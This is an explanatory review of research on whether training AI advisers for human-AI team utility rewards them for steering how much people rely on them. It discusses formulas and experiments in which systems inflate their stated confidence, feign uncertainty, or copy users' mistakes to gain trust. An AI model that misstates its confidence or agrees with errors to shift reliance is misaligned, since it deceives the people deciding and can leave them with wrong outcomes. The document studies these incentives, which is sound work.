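# Does training AI for human-AI team results reward it for steering how much people rely on it?

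## Scoring an AI system on what a human-AI team achieves

In AI-advised decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, and can follow or ignore it. Developers build systems this way for high-stakes work partly because people want a human to be accountable for the outcome and partly because some laws prohibit full automation.

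The two broad ways to score an AI system that advises people are standalone accuracy and team utility. Standalone accuracy is how often the system is right when its own answers count as final. Most training aims at some version of this. Team utility is the value of the decision that the person and the system reach together, minus a penalty for the person's effort. It looks like the better target, since the final decision is what affects the patient or the borrower. But team utility depends on whether the person follows the advice, so a system can raise its score by giving better advice or by changing which advice people follow. Researchers disagree about whether the second method is a danger.

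A team's score can differ widely from the AI system's score alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 physicians and trainees on difficult written kidney cases, counting an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants working alone were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. The suggestions raised participants' accuracy by about 20 percentage points but left it about 20 points below the model's.

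Most of the shortfall came from good advice that participants didn't use. The advised group first answered unaided. In 178 responses, the participant was wrong at first while GPT-5 was right, and participants corrected only 85 of them. A wrong suggestion spoiled one of the 69 responses that were right at first. These were neat written cases with a single diagnosis each, so the balance between unused good advice and harmful bad advice could well differ on a hospital ward. The overall shortfall is common, though. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI help beat people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone.

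### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's standard review of older work on autopilots and factory controls, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows the advice, partly follows it or decides alone. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because they find that switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand.

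People can rely on automation too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a system where it is wrong or worse than one's own judgment. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills showed under-reliance when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, and most of what happened in the kidney trial was also under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice where it is better than one's own judgment and not where it is worse.

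Trust is a poor guide to which of these is happening. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with language-model agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights. Letting people edit the agent's plan and supervise its steps helped them repair mistakes, but it did not make their trust match the results. The paper suggests this was probably because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong.

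Reliance is hard to measure directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of counting appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies include cases where the person is right to begin with, the advice agrees, and the final answer is right. By this count, someone who blindly accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time would appear to rely on it appropriately 90% of the time. Another ten studies leave these cases out, because agreement gives no evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad. By their method, the relevant figure from the kidney trial is 85 out of 178. The remaining two studies assess whether the system's influence helped or harmed the decision. Reliance on chatbots is even harder to measure because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, chat records mostly show what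 users type next, not what they go on to decide.

All of these counts are ways to grade the person after the truth is known. When deciding, the person has only a probability, which the system often supplies. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so about 70% of answers given at 70% confidence turn out to be correct.

### The accept-or-solve model

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models what changes when an AI system is trained for the team's results. The system gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision adds 1 to the team's score, and a mistake subtracts β, where β is at least 1. Solving the task alone also subtracts λ for the time and effort, while accepting the answer subtracts nothing. A person working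 alone is right with the same probability, a, on every case.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is rational and takes the stated confidence at face value. Call that confidence p. Accepting then earns, on average, p − (1 − p)β, which is the same as (1 + β)p − β. Solving earns (1 + β)a − β − λ. Setting accepting at least equal to solving and cancelling the β gives (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ. The person therefore accepts whenever p is at or above the threshold

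c = a − λ/(1 + β).

The threshold falls as the deduction for solving (λ) grows, and rises with the person's accuracy (a) and the penalty for mistakes (β). Suppose the person never errs (a = 1), solving deducts half a unit from the team's score (λ = 0.5), and a mistake deducts one unit (β = 1). Then c = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Solving always scores 0.5, and accepting scores 2p − 1. If the person were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would drop to 0.55. If instead the penalty for mistakes were five units, it would rise to about 0.92.

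| Chance the advice is right, truthfully stated | Person's choice | Team earns, on average | The other choice would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Solve | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.74 | Solve | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.76 | Accept | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | Accept | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The team's score rises only slightly at the threshold, from 0.50 just below it to 0.52 just above, but further gains in accuracy raise the score only above it. Below 0.75 the person ignores the advice, so improving its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 adds nothing, while improving it from 0.76 to 0.90 adds 0.28. Log-loss, the usual training objective, penalises a low probability on the true answer whether or not anyone would have followed the advice. A system trained on team utility, by contrast, has reason to give up accuracy where people will do the work themselves in exchange for accuracy where they will follow the advice. Bansal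 and colleagues often found that trade in their experiments.

The same score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the system assigns 90% to the wrong one of two answers and 10% to the right one, the person accepts the wrong answer and the formula gives 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8. If the system had been unsure, the person would have solved the task and the team would have scored 0.5.

The model is deliberately simple. Real people handle some cases better than others, and they combine advice with their own evidence instead of choosing between them. Bansal and colleagues warn that the policy they studied, in which the person stops deliberating whenever the system is confident, can be dangerous in real settings.

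### One number, two jobs

In this model, the stated confidence p gives the chance that the advice is right and also determines who acts. In the worked example, the team does best when p is accurate, but only because the person reads it literally and applies the correct threshold. If advice that is right 60% of the time is labeled 80%, the person accepts it and the team earns 0.20 instead of 0.50. If advice that is right 90% of the time is labeled 70%, the person does needless work and the team earns 0.50 instead of 0.80.

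*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy is often not enough to reveal the risk of over-reliance, and that researchers must also measure how the confidence affects people's behaviour. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which changing the displayed confidence changed people's judgments. They conclude that if people's responses depend on the presentation, the presentation is another thing to optimise. In their framework, the designer chooses what to show the person, such as a confidence score or a warning, based on the quality of the resulting decision.

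Other team objectives share this structure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) contrasts ordinary training, which minimises the error of the system's answer, with training that minimises the error of the final decision. The second kind needs a behaviour model, a formula that predicts what the person will do with the advice. In the paper's model, the person ignores the system when they feel sure and follows it with probability r when they feel unsure. The more often the system contradicts the person on cases where they felt sure, the lower r becomes. The paper uses "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably for r, which is reliance in the terms used above. The system's answers can therefore change how willing the person is to follow it, and that willingness is part of the formula that training optimises.

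The scoring is looser for chatbots. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on a score for whole conversations. The score adds success at the user's task to another language model's rating of the conversation, then subtracts a penalty for how much text the user has to read and write. This penalty has roughly the same role as λ. A third language model played the user during training, though people did try the finished system.

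### Incentives and intentions

An objective creates an incentive for any behaviour that would raise the score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score goes up if it gets better at predicting, but also if its recommendations make its audience easier to predict.

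*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for where such incentives can arise, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An incentive to control a variable is possible only if a path runs from the system's output, through that variable, to the score. The accept-or-solve model has such a path, because stated confidence affects whether the person accepts or solves, and that choice affects team utility. Scoring the system on standalone accuracy removes the path, because the person's choice no longer affects the score. The test shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or what kind of reliance it favours. An objective that favours honest confidence, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice, gives the system an incentive to shape reliance, and so does one that favours exaggeration.

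None of this implies that the system is trying to do anything. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of incentive: those present in the objective, those that are "revealed" because the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and those that a trained system actually pursues. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also stress that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little data or because training settled on a different solution.

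Whether a system intends to influence people is a further question, and writers disagree about what intention requires. Carroll and colleagues reserve the word for systems that people can understand as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. By the same test, an adviser that exaggerates its confidence intends the person to accept its advice if, with acceptance guaranteed, reporting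 its honest confidence would have been just as good for the adviser. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) sets a lower bar, treating influence as intentional whenever a system has an incentive to influence something and does so, however the system works inside. That definition is convenient for engineers, but it hides a difference that matters for team scores. Anyone can look for an incentive in the scoring formula before training starts, but showing that a system pursues it, let alone intends the result, requires evidence about the trained system.

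Views differ on whether training AI for team results rewards it for steering how much people rely on it, and whether that is a problem. One view is that it does, and that this is dangerous because the score depends partly on how the person responds, so training favours whatever influences the person, whether or not it gives them good reasons. A second view agrees that team scores reward shaping reliance but sees this as an advantage, because teams lose so much by ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice that a useful adviser has to affect which advice people follow. A third view blames stand-in measures, such as whether the person accepted a suggestion or rated it highly, which can rise while the team's real results get worse.

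## The view that team scores reward steering people

The case for this view starts from a short formula. Suppose the AI system's advice is right with probability m, the person working alone is right with probability a, and the person follows the advice with probability r. If r is the same whether the advice is good or bad, the team is right with probability

S = r·m + (1 − r)·a.

Training adjusts the system's parameters in whichever direction raises the score. Let θ be one of those parameters, and assume it can affect the advice and the person's reliance on it, but not the person's own skill. Then

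dS/dθ = r · dm/dθ + (m − a) · dr/dθ.

The term r · dm/dθ rewards better advice, in proportion to how often the person follows it. The term (m − a) · dr/dθ rewards changes in reliance. The score goes up when the person follows the system more if the system is more accurate than the person, and when they follow it less if it is less accurate. The formula doesn't include how the change came about, so honest confidence, a clearer explanation, false certainty and flattery earn the same reward if they shift reliance by the same amount.

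With the accuracies found in the kidney trial, the formula gives the advised group's 57.5% accuracy if people follow about 51% of GPT-5's advice. From there, making the model ten percentage points more accurate would add about five points to the team's accuracy, and raising reliance by ten points would add about four. The fit is loose because the participants were better at rejecting bad suggestions than the formula assumes. As models improve, raising reliance becomes more useful relative to improving the model, because the gap m − a widens and fewer mistakes remain to fix.

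Because the score is an average, it can reward a system for getting people to follow its advice indiscriminately. Suppose that in 100 cases the system alone would get 80 right and the person alone would get 60 right. If the person follows half the advice at random, the team gets 70 right on average, and the person accepts 10 of the system's 20 mistakes. If the system persuades the person to follow 90% of its advice, still at random, the team gets 78 right, but the person accepts 18 mistakes and is no better at telling good advice from bad.

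Counting the person's effort strengthens the incentive to increase reliance. In the accept-or-solve model, team utility changes with reliance r at the rate (1 + β)(m − a) + λ, which is positive whenever m is above the threshold c. In the earlier example, more reliance raises team utility when the advice is right more than 75% of the time, even though the person never errs when solving alone.

Researchers who study predictions that change what they predict use a similar split, which also fits the click-predicting recommender described earlier. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write a new model's error as its error on current data plus the change in error caused by deploying it. They call reducing the first part "learning" and exploiting the second "steering". *Performative Power* (2022) states that the distinction applies to objectives in general. The best model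 chosen for learning and steering together scores at least as well on its own objective as one chosen as if people's behaviour were fixed.

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward steering, though, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Likewise, a team score rewards changing how much people rely on the system only if training accounts for how they respond to it. It does when developers score the system on fresh interactions with people or include a model of human behaviour in the training objective.

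The argument also requires that something other than better advice can change reliance, r. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation as well left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Explanations did improve accuracy in a separate experiment with logic questions from a law-school admission test, where people who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. A team score would rightly reward those explanations, but the worry is that it would equally reward an explanation that raised reliance without helping people judge the advice.

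### A credit-risk model that people always ignored

Bansal and colleagues built the accept-or-solve model into training and tested this on two synthetic datasets and four real ones: two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. They trained linear models and small neural networks. The main experiments assumed the same person who never errs, with a threshold of 75% and a score of 0.5 for solving.

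Training was hard to start because a model with random initial settings had low confidence in most cases. The simulated person therefore ignored it, and small changes to the model did not change the score. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

On credit-risk data from the company FICO, the linear model then became uncertain about everything. The table shows average results for the linear models on three of the real datasets, before and after training on team utility.

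| Dataset | Standalone accuracy | Expected team utility | Team utility from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (Fico) | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The Fico model's accuracy fell by 0.247, to about chance. This didn't lower the team's score, because the person now decided every case alone and earned 0.5 each time. Training had pushed r in the formula above to zero. The score used in training rose slightly, but the team lost advice that had helped it make correct decisions.

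Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a mismatch between loss and metric, meaning that training minimises a different quantity from the one people care about. To check whether the training method had got stuck in a poor solution, they cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. The mismatch remained, with expected utility rising on all six datasets while utility from actual outcomes fell on five.

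At least part of the gap seems to come from the training formula. When the person accepts advice, the actual outcome earns 1 or −1, but expected utility instead uses the probability that the system gave to the true answer. If the system states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, accepting its advice earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The training formula gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 when the advice is right and 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 when it is wrong, which averages only 0.36. That is less than the 0.5 from solving, so the system scores better by sounding unsure and leaving the work to the person, although the team would do better if the person accepted the advice.

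The system could also raise its score by overstating its confidence. If it stated 100% confidence in the same advice, the formula would average 0.6. Bansal and colleagues describe expected utility as an incentive for calibrated confidence, but when there are two possible answers and people accept the advice, the formula gives a higher score for higher stated confidence whenever the advice is right more than half the time. On the hospital data and one of the synthetic datasets, where the linear model still gave advice, it made more high-confidence predictions than the original.

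Across six datasets and two kinds of model, training on team utility raised expected utility in 10 of 12 comparisons but raised utility from actual outcomes in only three, all on synthetic data. In one of these three, the linear model's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693, but utility from actual outcomes rose from 0.593 to 0.654 because the model lost accuracy in cases where the person would have ignored it anyway.

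The Fico collapse is good evidence that training will change reliance a lot if the formula rewards it. It is weaker evidence against team scores themselves, since a score based on actual outcomes would have penalised the collapse. The collapse also depended on the person never making mistakes. When Bansal and colleagues lowered the person's accuracy to 80%, the Fico model no longer became uncertain about everything, and expected utility rose from 0.257 to 0.390.

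### Team training with trust held fixed

Some team training gives the system no reward for changing reliance. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assume that a person follows advice on a case when their confidence in their own answer is at or below some threshold. In this model, the system cannot change the threshold or the person's confidence, so the reliance term in the derivative is zero. The system does best by being accurate where people are unsure, so Mahmood and colleagues weight each training example by one minus people's estimated confidence on it.

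In a test, 130 people recruited online classified pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. People working with the weighted model got 75% right, compared with 68% for those working with a standard model, although the weighted model was less accurate alone (67% against 73%). Most of the gain came on images where people had low confidence. On everyday objects, the weighted model was much less accurate than the standard one (63% against 86%), but people working with it did no worse, apparently because they could see for themselves what the objects were.

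This study counts against the claim that all team training rewards steering, because real people did better with a system trained for the team, and the training objective gave no credit for influencing them. But the training assumed that people's trust would stay fixed, which is a strong assumption. Each person saw only 18 images, and someone who spent months with an adviser that misidentified a third of everyday objects might well stop taking its advice about dogs.

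### Earning trust by copying mistakes

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge an adviser partly by whether it agrees with them. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person saw one of three models in the first 20 cases, which Lu and Yin had picked because people tend to feel sure about them. All three models were right 70% of the time, but they agreed with the majority of people in 40%, 70% or 100% of cases. The model that always agreed with the majority also made the same mistakes.

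All three models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. People who had seen the most agreement followed that advice more than people who had seen the least, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases. After that, reliance depended on accuracy, and the effect of agreement disappeared. So an adviser gains from agreeing mainly where people get little feedback, as in college admissions or long-term investment.

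Language models can also benefit from agreeing with users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a model that affirmed their views more than one that did not, and they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. These results measure trust and approval rather than reliance.

Amin and colleagues built this tendency into a training objective, like designers of robots that plan around a person's trust. In their model, where people follow the system only when they feel unsure, the probability of following it is r = 1 − d, where d is the share of confident cases in which the system contradicts them. Let h be the person's error rate in unsure cases and e the system's. The team's error rate in those cases is then

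(1 − d)·e + d·h = e + d·(h − e).

The system cannot change the person's errors in confident cases, so they are a constant and do not affect training. The system can raise the team score by lowering e, which means giving better advice to people who are unsure, or by lowering d, which means contradicting people less when they are sure. Lowering d raises the score in proportion to h − e, the system's advantage over the person. The more useful the advice is in unsure cases, the more the score rises when the system agrees in confident ones.

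Suppose a person errs in 20% of the cases where they are confident and 40% of the cases where they are unsure. Two AI systems each err in 20% of the unsure cases. In the confident cases, one system is always right and the other copies whatever the person thinks.

| In confident cases, the system | Contradicts the person | Person follows it when unsure | Team's error rate when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
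| Is always right | 20% | 80% | 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24 |
| Copies the person, mistakes included | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |

The copying system scores better. To match it, the truthful system would have to cut its own error rate in unsure cases from 20% to 15%.

Accuracy does earn some trust in this model, since people are usually right when they feel sure. If there are two possible answers and the system's errors are independent of the person's, a system that is wrong in 30% of the cases where the person feels sure contradicts the person in 38% of them. Eliminating all those errors lowers the figure to 20%. The person is wrong in all the remaining contradictions, so the system can reduce them further only by copying the person's mistakes.

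The example assumes that the system can change its advice in confident cases without affecting the rest, which may not be possible with a single model. Amin and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, and prove that increasing agreement can reduce accuracy in unsure cases. As the model approaches the one that agrees best, the accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained grows without limit, provided the two goals keep pulling its parameters in opposing directions. Their lower bound on this loss is higher when people's confident judgments are less accurate.

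Amin and colleagues then tested several models on WoofNette, the collection of objects and dog breeds from the earlier experiment, this time with simulated people. They generated the simulated people's answers from error patterns in a pilot study of real people, and used the reliance formula to decide when the simulated people followed the advice. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time alone.

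| What the model learned to do | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate overall | 69.87% | 69.13% |
| Agree with people where they are confident | 61.71% | 60.73% |
| Be accurate where people are unsure | 61.01% | 69.96% |
| Minimise the team's errors, counting the effect on trust | 64.99% | 70.90% |

The model trained on the team's errors was about five points less accurate than the standard one but raised the team's accuracy by 1.8 points. It beat the model that concentrated on unsure cases by 0.9 of a point, which gives a rough idea of how much attention to trust added. Winning trust was no use without good advice, since the model trained only to agree left the team doing worse than people alone. (Using separate models to agree and to correct did better than any single model, at about 75%.)

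These gains are small, given that the simulated people followed the same formula that training had optimised for. The experiment supports the claim that training can exploit a link between agreement and reliance, but it does not show that real people would respond the same way. The accuracy figures also do not separate cases where the model copied a person's mistake from cases where it agreed because the person was right.

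### When copied mistakes change decisions

A defender of team scores can reply that the copied mistakes do no harm. In the worked example, the person ignores the system when they feel sure, so a system that repeats their errors changes none of those decisions, and the person makes better decisions when they feel unsure. This is correct within the formula, but not if people who feel sure sometimes listen to the system.

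The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that team scores do reward steering people. When the AI contradicted them, people who had rated their confidence in their own answer lowest switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time. Those who had rated it highest still switched 35.9% of the time. This was an exploratory analysis of 27 people on puzzles they found hard, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work.

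If that rate applies in the worked example and half of all cases are confident ones, a truthful system would correct 35.9% of the person's confident mistakes, reducing their error rate in those cases from 20% to 12.8%. The team's overall error rate would be 18.4% with the truthful system and 20% with the copying one, so a score based on what people really do would favour telling the truth. The reliance formula would still favour copying, because it assumes that confident people never listen. It would predict that copying lowers the error rate from 22% to 20%, when copying would actually raise it from 18.4% to 20%. A developer who tested the system only on people simulated with that formula would miss this increase.

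Copied mistakes also matter when one person is sure about a case and another is not. The WoofNette simulation allows for this because it draws a new confidence threshold for every decision, so the same picture can count as a confident case one time and an unsure one the next. If a model gives one answer per picture and copies a human mistake, it also shows that mistake to people who would not have made it, and some of them will follow it.

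A more accurate behaviour model would not always remove the reward for copying. If only a fifth of cases were confident ones, the team's error rate would be 21.8% with the truthful system and 20% with the copying one, even if confident people listened 35.9% of the time. The copying system would deserve its higher score by the team's own standard. But it would get that score by increasing reliance in some cases while leaving mistakes in others that the truthful system would have corrected. In medicine, the patients left with wrong diagnoses would not be the ones who benefited.

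## The view that steering reliance is part of good teamwork

The opposite view starts from how people use advice when nobody steers them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials, so participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted it. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. As a result, they were right only about 64% of the time, because their overrides added about twice as many errors as they removed.

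People also make the opposite mistake of giving advice too little weight. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that people usually move about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when moving halfway would be more accurate. But in the paper's own five experiments, access to AI advice nearly stopped people from answering "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. An adviser that doesn't try to change how much people rely on it does nothing to correct either error.

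Defenders of steering also argue that an adviser can't avoid influencing people. This is the argument from nudging. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects what people choose but leaves every option open. Advice has to appear with some confidence score, some wording or no indication of confidence, and each of these affects how often people follow it. Defenders conclude that since the designer has to pick one, they should pick whichever leads to the best decisions.

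A score based on real outcomes also penalises talking people into mistakes. In the main accept-or-solve example, persuading the person to accept the AI's answer instead of solving the task adds 0.5 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts 1.5 if it is wrong.

Selective steering can also score much higher than indiscriminate persuasion. In the earlier example of 100 cases, persuading the person to follow a random 90% of the advice gave 78 right answers. The person is right 60% of the time alone, so if their errors are independent of the system's, they would be right in 12 of the 20 cases the system gets wrong. Steering them to the better answer every time would then give 92 right answers. This is a reason to expect a good team score to favour appropriate reliance. But a system can earn those extra points only if it can tell its good advice from its bad advice. If it can't, and it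 is more accurate than the person, it scores best by pushing all of its advice.

### Inflating confidence on purpose

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether overstating an adviser's confidence could improve people's decisions. They used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. People identified the art period of a painting, the US city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census details.

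Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale whose midpoint meant they were unsure. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their own answer. Confident answers raised their pay if right and lowered it if wrong. Participants knew the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on individual questions.

The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these averages so that the advice would be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.074, where zero is perfect.

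They first recorded how 246 people responded to this advice. People changed their answer only about half the time, so the behaviour model has two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer, and another predicts how much they will change it if they do. Both use the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age, education and how well the person expects the AI to do.

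Vodrahalli and colleagues then used the behaviour model to find the way of restating the confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. Let A be the log-odds of the original advice, which is positive for one answer, negative for the other, and further from zero when the advice is more confident. The person sees the probability

g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)·(α|A| + β))).

The number α controls how quickly the displayed confidence rises with the original confidence, and β adds a fixed boost. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the advice unchanged. Neither number can be negative, so the formula never changes which answer the system recommends. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% confidence becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and confidence just above 50% becomes 73%. The fitted formula had a large β, so even low-confidence advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

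In the main test, 50 new people in the US did each task and were randomly assigned to see either the original or the inflated confidence. Inflating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account of the work from the university's AI institute, reports gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to two of the tasks with 50 people each in the UK. Final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with inflated confidence than with the original. The gain was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

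The first three columns of figures below come from the people whose responses trained the behaviour model, and the last comes from the UK test.

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People after original advice | Extra accuracy from inflation (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% | +8.5 points |
| City photos | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | +1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% | Not tested |
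| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | Not tested |

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They aimed to show that designers should consider how people respond to advice. The method also assumes that people don't adapt. The researchers based the behaviour model on people who saw the original confidence, and kept it fixed while the formula changed what people would see.

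### Why inflation helped

In all four tasks, the advice was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate than the people receiving it. Vodrahalli and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their results suggest that it matters a lot. In simulations, inflation added 0.7 points to final accuracy when the advice was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 3.1 points at 85%. In the UK test, the gain was five times as large for paintings, where the advice had its biggest advantage, as for city photos. Inflation raised the response rate less for paintings (10 points) than for city photos (17 points), so more frequent responses don't explain the larger gain. With only about 25 people in each group, the exact difference between the tasks is uncertain.

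The earlier formula for changes in reliance predicts this pattern and also predicts that inflation would do harm if the people were better than the system.

A further experiment on the paintings suggests that inflating the displayed confidence mainly made people follow more advice and did little to help them choose which advice to follow. Vodrahalli and colleagues assigned 100 people to four versions of the display. One version showed every recommendation at the same high confidence, so people couldn't use it to tell which advice was more reliable. After adjusting for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this display, about the same as the 28.5 points with the fitted formula, and by 19.0 points with the original confidence. The unadjusted gains were much closer, at 11.2, 12.8 and 10.2 points, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

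The published averages also combine questions where the advice was right with questions where it was wrong. The formula inflated both kinds of advice, and Stanford HAI reports that overstated wrong advice occasionally led people to wrong answers. Only about three of the 32 paintings had wrong advice, so the average could hide a large loss on them. For example, a 12-point gain on the other 29 paintings and a 25-point loss on these three would produce the 8.5-point gain in the UK. There is no evidence that the loss was this large, but the average alone can't rule it out.

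Zou replies that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that well-calibrated advice can't prevent mistakes if people ignore it. This is a fair defence of the average result, but it is less convincing where a few confident mistakes matter more than many small improvements, as they might in medicine.

### Overconfident AI in later experiments

Newer experiments are less favourable to overconfidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

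On eight puzzles, right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. On seven others, this pairing was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium confidence. People were also more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when that advice came with high confidence. An index of this tendency was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice.

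Fregosi and colleagues describe their findings as a partial contrast with those of Vodrahalli and colleagues. A likely reason is that the two experiments distorted confidence differently. Inflation makes all advice look surer but still shows more reliable advice as more confident, whereas the mismatched labels in the puzzle experiment made right advice look doubtful and wrong advice look certain. Weak advice can't explain the contrast, because the AI's advantage on the puzzles, about 24 points, was close to its advantage on the paintings. The conditions also used different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. The puzzle experiment is better evidence of how confident wrong advice affects people than of whether inflation works overall.

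Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to say which of three US cities a photo showed. Everyone worked with an AI that was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the 65% people managed alone. Only the AI's average stated confidence differed between the groups.

| Average stated confidence | Advice that people adopted | Gain in accuracy from advice |
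|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The AI's overconfidence raised reliance, as it did for Vodrahalli and colleagues, but people gained less from the advice. The AI's small advantage explains only part of this. If people had followed more of the advice at random, the rise in reliance from 57% to 70% should have added about half a point to their accuracy. Instead, their gain was 4.7 points smaller, so they must also have become worse at choosing which advice to follow. Only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

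In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About 74% of people with the overconfident AI now recognised that it was overconfident. The group accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and gained 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people with the calibrated AI. They also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before. So a developer who inflates an AI's confidence to help people may lose the benefit by telling them about it.

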